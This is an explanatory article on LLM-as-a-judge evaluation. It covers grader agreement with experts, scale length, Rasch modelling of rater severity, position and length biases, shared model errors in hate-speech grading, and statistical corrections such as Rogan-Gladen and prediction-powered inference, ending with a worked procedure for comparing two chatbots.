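Because the experts agreed almost unanimously, the grader's mistakes are easy to identify. The grader passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts had failed, and failed 2.1% of those that most had passed. False passes included cases where the submission mentioned the right value but gave a different one as its answer. False fails often occurred because the grader required exact wording where experts accepted an equivalent.

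Singh and colleagues chose criteria that suited this kind of agreement. They kept only those with a weight of at least 3 out of 5, to focus on substantive requirements, and removed some redundant passes. They acknowledge that the 96.2% agreement may not hold for minor formatting checks.

A bigger limitation is that three experts can agree that a report gives the required figure without agreeing that the figure matters. In MKA, the person who wrote the rubric and chose the weights made that judgement. A second expert reviewed each task, but the agreement study didn't test whether another expert would have written similar criteria. The disagreement that appears when people grade a whole report may therefore remain as unmeasured disagreement about what to check.

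A list of criteria can also miss serious mistakes. The AI grader receives the submission and the rubric but not the source files. If a report meets all 71 criteria but contains an invented legal requirement that none of them covers, it still gets full marks. Factual checks also don't measure whether the report is easy to follow or its recommendation is wise. Experts who compared whole pieces of work in GDPval could consider these things, and they agreed only 71% of the time.

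A developer could test how much this matters by asking experts which of two submissions they would rather use, without showing them the rubric. If they often chose the one with the lower rubric score, the criteria would miss much of what they value, and the near-perfect agreement on criteria would be a poor guide to quality.

### Does the length of the scale matter?

Li and colleagues had their students and models score every item on three scales. Agreement between the students' average scores and the models' average scores was 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.81 from 0 to 10 and 0.84 from 0 to 100. They conclude that AI graders match people most closely on the 0–5 scale.

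The evidence for this is weak. The first and last figures are nearly the same, and there is no obvious reason why the middle scale should be worse than both a shorter and a longer one. Most of the dip came from the six male students, whose agreement with the models fell from 0.84 on the 0–5 scale to 0.75 on the 0–10 scale. The women's fell only from 0.83 to 0.81. Agreement among the men was also lower on the 0–10 scale, while agreement among the models was slightly higher. A few people may have used that scale differently.

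The best scale also varied between benchmarks. It was 0–100 for sentence similarity and 0–10 for MT-Bench. With only 25 items from each benchmark, these differences could easily be due to chance. The best ICC for MT-Bench was 0.57, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

Raters could also use fractions on every scale, so the experiment tested the range of numbers, not the number of grades. Its results don't show whether a rubric should describe three grades or seven.

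Models can grade the same item differently on different scales, even after their scores are converted to the same range. A model's converted scores on the three scales had an average ICC of 0.95 for toxicity but 0.74 for MT-Bench answers. Some of this inconsistency may be random, because the researchers ran the models at a setting that varies their answers. Still, a developer shouldn't compare a score of 4 out of 5 from one study with 80 out of 100 from another.

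### Separating a rater's severity from the item

An agreement figure can't show whether a grader is too strict, misreads one question or avoids the middle of the scale. The many-facet Rasch model estimates such differences separately. It describes how a rater chooses between two neighbouring grades, k − 1 and k:

log[P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applies it to hate speech. Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the threshold for moving up to grade k. The question of whether a comment calls for violence has a higher δ than the question of whether it is insulting, because fewer comments get a high grade on it. Severe raters are reluctant to give high grades, so here they flag fewer comments.

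Suppose θ is 1, and δ and τₖ are both 0.5. A rater with a severity of 0 is equally likely to choose either of the two grades. A rater with a severity of −0.5 chooses the higher one 62% of the time, and a rater with a severity of 0.5 chooses it 38% of the time. Because the model estimates severity separately, it can adjust a comment's score for the strictness of its raters.

The thresholds show whether raters use the scale as intended. On a scale of three grades, take a comment, question and rater for which θ − δ − α is 0.5:

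| Thresholds | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order: τ₁ = −1, τ₂ = 1 | 12% | 55% | 33% |
| Disordered: τ₁ = 1, τ₂ = −1 | 23% | 14% | 63% |

With the disordered thresholds, the middle grade is never the most likely one, however mild or hateful the comment, so the three-grade scale works more like a yes-or-no question.

Sachdeva and Boudol used a public dataset in which 11,143 people answered ten questions about 50,070 social media comments, from how negative a comment is to whether it calls for mass killing. Nine models answered the same questions about 5,990 of the comments. The models' answers ranked the comments much as people's answers did, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Each comment's score combines several raters' answers to all ten questions, so a single answer from one model would be a less accurate guide.

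On 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people, all nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning that they gave high grades more readily. Llama 3.3 70B was the most lenient in this sense, with a severity of −1.27, compared with −0.18 for GPT-5.4. For the same comment and question, Llama's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring grades are about three times GPT-5.4's. In a wider test of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less. A forum that replaced one model with another could therefore remove many more comments, even if both models ranked them in the same order.

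The gap between models and people also depended on the question. All nine models were more likely to say that a comment contains hate speech than their general severity predicted, but they were mostly less likely to say that it dehumanises people or calls for violence or mass killing. For one comment about violence against disabled people, 75% of people said that it called for mass killing, but only one of the nine models did. It isn't clear that the people were right, because the question asks whether the comment calls for "the deliberate killing of a large group of people", and a literal reader could fairly say no.

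The models' thresholds were in order for questions about sentiment and respect but disordered for dehumanisation, violence and mass killing. Yet the models agreed well on violence, with an alpha of 0.76. They may have mostly chosen the ends of that scale, which would explain both the agreement and the disorder. The dataset's creators had already merged the five grades for mass killing into two because human raters' thresholds were out of order too. So the disorder comes as much from the question as from the models, and merging grades is a sensible remedy.

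### Position and length

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the repeatable but biased graders mentioned earlier, both had a reliability of 0.99 when Norman and colleagues ran the same MT-Bench pairs again. Swapping the order of the two replies changed Qwen's verdict on 19% of the pairs and Gemini's on 12%. On JudgeBench, the rates rose to 37% and 22%. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the swap changed only about 4% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 2% on JudgeBench.

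A grader can also change its verdicts often without favouring either position. MiniMax M2.7 changed 18% of its verdicts on MT-Bench, but the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out.

These rates of change are safer to use than the study's measure of position bias, which is the distance between one position's win rate and 50%. The reported value for Qwen is 0.192, which implies that one position wins 69% of the time. But when a grader sees every pair in both orders and picks the same member of the pair both times, each position wins once. To reach 69%, Qwen would have to change its verdict on at least 38% of the pairs, twice the reported rate. A different treatment of ties or another formula probably explains the discrepancy.

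Norman and colleagues also conclude that these graders hardly favour long replies. For every grader, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. That is surprisingly small, because even two unrelated quantities would typically have a correlation of around 0.02, positive or negative, in 2,391 comparisons. If longer replies are sometimes better because they are more complete, an accurate grader should also show a positive correlation. The low figures may reflect how the researchers calculated the correlation more than how the graders behave. A clearer test would be to add sentences with no new information to a reply and check whether its grade rises.

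### A model's own outputs

Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave unnaturally high scores to their own text. Singh and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing a grader from OpenAI, since their benchmark compares Google's Gemini with its competitors. They see no sign that the grader favours OpenAI's models, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models they tested.

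The grader could still be favouring Astra even though Astra came last. Astra met 50.2% of the harder criteria, compared with 53.0% for the next model, and a neutral grader might have put it further behind. The researchers could check by comparing the grader's mistakes on each model's work. For example, the grader would be favouring Astra if it wrongly passed 12% of the criteria Astra failed but only 5% of those the other models failed. The 50 expert-graded submissions could reveal a large difference of this kind but not a small one.

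MKA's criteria leave little room for favouritism because they specify the expected answer. A grader has far more freedom when it decides which report is better overall. GDPval's automated grader is more worrying because it agreed less with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models, though favouritism is not the only possible explanation.

### Errors that graders share

Using graders from several companies reduces the risk that one model's preference for its own work decides the result. It doesn't help with errors that all the models make. The hate-speech study allows a check, because it reports how well the models agreed with each other and with people on each question:

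| Question | Agreement among people (alpha) | Agreement among models (alpha) | Models against the median person (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the comment respectful? | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Does it call for violence? | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Does it call for mass killing? | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Does it contain hate speech? | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The nine models agreed with each other much better than people did on whether a comment contains hate speech, but they matched the median person worse on this question than on any of the other nine. They agreed with each other almost as much here as on respect, where they matched the median person best, so high agreement among the models did not guarantee accuracy. A vote among the models would not have helped, because they all leaned towards saying yes. Sachdeva and Boudol suspect that safety training taught the models to treat negative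 language near the name of a social group as hate speech.

Some of the shared errors depend on the group a comment targets. All nine models gave high grades to comments about Muslims more readily than the human scale predicted, and they generally did so less readily for comments about gay people. An overall agreement figure hides this because errors in opposite directions can offset each other. A forum that used these grades to remove comments would apply stricter rules to speech about one group than to speech about another.

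In the study by Li and colleagues, by contrast, the six models disagreed with each other about the MT-Bench answers, so averaging more models' grades would probably bring the result closer to the human average.

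## How can an imperfect AI grader still give a trustworthy measurement?

Many of an AI grader's individual grades may be wrong, but a team that knows how often it errs can still estimate a system's true score. Suppose a grader passes 90% of good answers and fails 80% of bad ones. If a chatbot's answers were all bad, the grader would still pass 20% of them, and if they were all good, it would pass 90%. It actually passes 62%, which is 42 points along this 70-point range. The estimated share of good answers is therefore:

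(0.62 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 60%

In general, let p be the share of all answers that the grader passes, q₁ the share of good answers it passes, and q₀ the share of bad answers it fails. Then:

estimated pass rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. It restores the differences between systems that grading errors shrink.

The correction also magnifies random error. Dividing by 0.70 multiplies the variance by 1 / 0.70², or about 2. If the grader marks 1,000 answers, its raw pass rate of 62% has a margin of error of 3.0 points, which the correction widens to 4.3 points. These margins assume that the team knows q₀ and q₁ exactly, but in practice it has to estimate them from answers that people have also graded.

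### Counting the uncertainty in the error rates

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the AI grades n answers, and people find m₁ good answers and m₀ bad ones in a separate sample, the variance of the estimated pass rate θ is about:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

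With 1,000 AI grades and 200 human ones (120 good answers and 80 bad), the margin of error in the example grows from 4.3 to 8.0 points. More AI grades shrink only the first term, so the margin would still be 6.8 points even with an unlimited number of them. For small samples, Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary passes and fails to each count before calculating the interval. In simulations with 200 human grades, their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw AI score nearly always missed it.

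If people had graded 200 random answers and the team had ignored the AI, the margin would also have been 6.8 points, so the correction gains nothing here. It uses the human grades only to estimate the AI's error rates, not to estimate the chatbot's pass rate directly. The correction helps most when the pass rate is 50%. Even then, by a formula from Lee and colleagues, a grader that is equally accurate on good and bad answers has to be right about 85% of the time before the correction can beat human grades alone.

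None of the seven graders tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous chatbots replied better. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier task for the grader, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met the condition.

Lee and colleagues also show how to divide the human-graded sample between good and bad answers:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]

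The team first estimates the error rates from a small pilot, with perhaps ten answers of each kind. In the example, the rule then gives 93 bad answers and 107 good ones out of 200. The rule is better than an equal split when most answers are good. At a true pass rate of 90%, the margin is 7.6 points with an equal split, 6.3 with the rule and 6.2 with a simple random sample, so the rule is mainly useful to a team that would otherwise collect equal numbers. It is also hard to follow with new answers, because nobody knows which are good until a person grades them.

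### When the mix of answers changes

The basic correction stays accurate when the share of good answers changes, provided the grader's error rates on good and bad answers stay the same. Suppose a team measures those error rates on an old chatbot's answers, 60% of which are good, and then tests a new chatbot with 90% good answers. The AI grader passes 83% of the new answers, and the correction gives (0.83 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 90%, the correct share.

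The correction fails if the new answers are harder to grade. Suppose a third chatbot also has 60% good answers, but its mistakes are subtler, so the grader rejects only 60% of the bad ones instead of 80%. The grader then passes 70% of all answers, and the correction gives 71% instead of the true 60%. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group, and combining the results. This works if answers within each group are about equally hard to grade.

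### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of the human grades. It takes the AI's average grade on a large sample and adds the average difference between the human and AI grades on a small one:

estimate = AI average on the large sample + average of (human grade − AI grade) on the small sample

Suppose the AI passes 62% of 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 200 other answers from the same chatbot, people pass 118 (59%) and the AI passes 123 (61.5%). The human pass rate is 2.5 points lower, so the estimate of the share people would pass among the 10,000 is 62 − 2.5 = 59.5%. The margin of error depends mostly on how much the difference between the human and AI grades varies from answer to answer. Most of these differences are zero, since people and the AI give most answers the same grade.

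A tuned version gives the AI grades less weight when they are less informative:

estimate = human average + λ × (AI average on the large sample − AI average on the small sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the AI. For pass-or-fail grades and a very large AI sample, using the best λ is equivalent to finding how often people pass the answers that the AI passed and the answers that it failed, then applying those two rates to the large sample. Suppose people passed 107 of the 123 answers that the AI passed (87%) and 11 of the 77 that it failed (14%). If the AI passed 62% of the large sample, the estimated human pass rate is 0.62 × 107/123 + 0.38 × 11/77, or about 59.4%.

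Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the methods and give variance formulas for each. For the grader in the example, with 200 human grades and unlimited AI grades, the formulas give these margins of error:

| Method | If 60% of answers are good | If 90% of answers are good |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades only | ±6.8 points | ±4.2 points |
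| Basic correction | ±6.8 | ±6.2 |
| PPI | ±5.2 | ±4.5 |
| Tuned PPI | ±4.8 | ±3.4 |

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI always has smaller variance than the basic correction in large samples. But ordinary PPI can do worse than human grades alone, as in the second column. The tuned version avoids this when λ is well chosen.

Both versions of PPI need a human-graded sample with the same mix of answers as the large sample. If the team had applied the old chatbot's average difference of −2 points to the new chatbot, PPI would have given 83 − 2 = 81%, not 90%. So PPI is better when people can grade a random sample of the answers under test, and the basic correction is better when the only human grades come from a different mix of answers.

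### Getting more from a few human grades

Having people check only the answers that the AI failed can make the score less accurate. In the example, they would find the good answers that the AI failed (6% of all answers) but miss the bad ones that it passed (8%). The score would rise from 62% to 68%, further from the true 60%. A team can check AI-failed answers more often than AI-passed ones if it calculates the human pass rate separately for each group and weights each rate by the group's share of all answers.

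Two methods from 2026 reduce error further by accepting some bias. One changes the calculation, and the other changes which items people grade.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the system's failure rate and the AI grader's two error rates together, by finding the values that best fit all the human and AI grades. It keeps each error rate within a range calculated from the human grades. If people found 80 bad answers and the AI failed 64 of them, the estimated share of bad answers that the AI fails would have to lie between roughly 74% and 84%. These ranges are 75% intervals, so they will sometimes exclude the correct value.

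This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as tuned PPI, roughly as much as adding 10% more human grades would. Applying it separately to answers the grader was more and less confident about reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human grades. The limits' benefit is a little surprising because they come from the same human grades as the rest of the estimate, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover this reuse. They also warn that the rate of false alarms matters most when failures are rare. Suppose 2% of answers are bad, and a grader flags 90% of these and 5% of the good ones. A team that thought the false-alarm rate was 4% would estimate that 3.1% of answers were bad.

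*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses several other AI models to choose which items people should grade. The grader and the other models grade every item, and the team calculates how well the grader agrees with the others. It then draws 20 random samples and picks the one in which this agreement is closest to its value for the whole set. People grade only that sample. Across 15 datasets, the error was 18.7% lower on average than with a random sample, and the method needed about a third fewer human grades for the same accuracy.

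Shen and colleagues estimate how often a system fails, while Unell and colleagues estimate how well a grader agrees with people, which helps a team decide whether to use the grader at all. The advantage over random sampling was smaller for that decision. Their method also assumes that a sample with unusual agreement between AI models will have unusual agreement between people and AI too. That may not hold if the AI models share errors that people don't make.

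### How many human grades can an AI grader save?

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the AI grader is no more accurate than the model it judges, these methods can at best halve the number of human grades needed, however many AI grades the team adds.

To see why, take the chatbot with 90% good answers. The grader in the example disagrees with people on 11% of its answers, so the grader makes more mistakes than there are bad answers to find. Tuned PPI then makes 200 human grades as useful as about 290. In general, the most that any unbiased method can do is multiply the value of the human grades by:

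1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human and AI grades. When the grader is no more accurate than the model, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the factor is at most 2.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Grades are pass or fail, and the human grades count as correct.
- People grade a random sample of the answers.
- The method is unbiased and uses only the grades, not the content of the answers.
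- The AI agrees with people at least half of the time, but no more often than the model gives good answers.

Dorner and colleagues also prove a similar limit for PPI when the AI gives a probability instead of a verdict. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum factor rises from 2 to 4. The actual savings are often much smaller. In their calculations for pass-or-fail grades on MMLU (a multiple-choice test) and MT-Bench, the best possible factor exceeded 2 only when strong models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B.

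The limit doesn't apply when grading an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, the MKA grader described earlier works from a list of expected values. At its error rates, if 70% of criteria were met, combining its grades with human grades of a random sample would give about the same precision as using six times as many human grades alone. The savings are smallest for new models whose answers are hard to check, which is where developers most want them.

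The correction is needed even when agreement is high. Dorner and colleagues show that with an 85% agreement rate, the raw score can be up to 15 points too high or too low. In an extreme case, the ranking reverses completely. Suppose a grader marks a yes-or-no test using its own answers as the key, and every model tested gets right everything the grader does and more. Better models disagree with more of the grader's mistakes, so the best model gets the lowest score.

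### When two systems share one correction

A correction measured on one system can be badly wrong for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. Mistral Large was the grader:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
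|---|---|---|
| Raw AI grades | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Basic correction, same error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Basic correction, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned PPI, separate human grades | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error in the raw grades much worse. Mistral barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The correction divides by this value, and dividing by such small numbers turns a small mismatch in the error rates into a large error in the score.

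Tuned PPI got the direction right but overstated the lead. PPI is unbiased with random samples, so an unlucky split of the questions may partly explain the error. Doubling the number of human grades narrowed the interval, but it was still above the true lead.

Comparing the grader's error rates on each system can reveal this problem, but it can miss a smaller difference. On mathematics questions, Gemma's true lead was 0.3 points. The data were consistent with Mistral grading both models equally well, yet correcting both scores with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats the check as a warning sign, not as proof that sharing error rates is safe.

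No version of the correction removes mistakes in the human grades. Suppose 60% of answers are good, and people pass all of the good ones plus a quarter of the bad ones, because the errors are hard to spot. The human pass rate is then 70%, and the corrected AI score will be close to that. If the AI grader catches errors that people miss, the correction will cancel that advantage. Better human grades, such as adjudicated ones, would help, but more grades of the same kind would not.

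### From pass or fail to ordinal grades

For an ordinal scale, the two error rates become a full error table. As before, Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an item of true grade i receives grade j, here from the AI. If θᵢ is the true share of grade i, the share that the AI gives grade j is:

pⱼ = Σᵢ θᵢ Tᵢⱼ

The correction solves these equations for the true shares, which amounts to multiplying by the inverse of T. Take this table for a grader that is reluctant to call answers good:

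| True grade | AI says poor | AI says fair | AI says good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Fair | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Good | 0% | 30% | 70% |

If the AI grades 19% of answers poor, 43% fair and 38% good, the solution is 20% poor, 30% fair and 50% good.

The solution becomes unstable when the AI treats two grades, or a grade and a mixture of others, almost alike. Suppose another AI grader calls 40% of fair answers "fair", but also 25% of poor and 25% of good answers. If the true share of fair answers rose from 0% to 100%, the share the AI calls fair would rise only from 25% to 40%. An error of one point in the AI's share therefore moves the estimate of the true share by nearly seven points. If the AI called 22% of answers fair, the estimate would be an impossible −20%.

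Rare grades also make the correction unstable. If 5% of answers have the lowest grade, a random sample of 200 includes only about ten of them, and a whole row of the table has to be estimated from those ten. Lee and colleagues simulated a six-step scale for conference papers, with 1,000 papers and 200 human grades. Averaged over ten runs, the correction reduced the error for "weak accept" from 62 papers to about 15. But for "weak reject" the error was about as large with the correction (20 papers too few) as without it (22 too many). The corrected counts for these two grades also varied by about 37 papers from run to run, compared with about 10 for the raw counts.

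A team can merge rare grades, or assume that the AI never misses by more than one step if the human grades support this. It can also ask a simpler question, such as what share of answers deserve at least a 4, which requires only two error rates. If people grade a random sample of the answers, the team can use prediction-powered inference (PPI), which doesn't require a table of error rates. For example, if the AI's average grade is 3.8 on the large sample, and people grade 0.3 lower on average than the AI on the small human-graded sample, the estimate is 3.5. Averaging treats the steps between grades as equal, but the team can instead use PPI to estimate the share of answers at each grade.

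### A procedure for a few hundred human grades

Suppose a team wants to compare two chatbots and can pay for 300 human grades.

1. Decide what to measure, such as each chatbot's pass rate and the difference between them. Fix the AI grader's version, instructions and scale before looking at any results.
2. Choose 150 prompts at random from the test and have people grade both chatbots' answers to them, without seeing the AI's grades or which chatbot wrote each answer. Have a second person grade some of the answers, within the same budget if necessary, to check whether the human grades are reliable enough to use as the standard.
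3. Run the AI grader on all the answers, including those that people graded.
4. Calculate q₀ and q₁ separately for each chatbot, with confidence intervals. If q₀ + q₁ − 1 is close to zero for either one, rely on the human grades for that chatbot.
5. Estimate each pass rate with tuned PPI, using only that chatbot's human grades. Keep the basic correction for cases where the human grades come from a different mix of answers and there is good reason to think the error rates still apply.
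6. Calculate the interval for the difference by repeatedly resampling the prompts, keeping the two answers to each prompt together. Resample the human-graded prompts and the rest separately, and repeat the whole calculation each time.
7. Report the raw AI scores, the human-only scores and the corrected scores, along with both error rates and the number of human grades per chatbot. If the interval for the difference includes zero, don't name a winner.

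With the grader in the example and pass rates near 60%, each chatbot's score would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The difference between the two scores would have a margin of about 8 points if the chatbots' results on the same prompts were unrelated. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 2,000 human grades, or somewhat fewer if the chatbots tend to fail on the same prompts.
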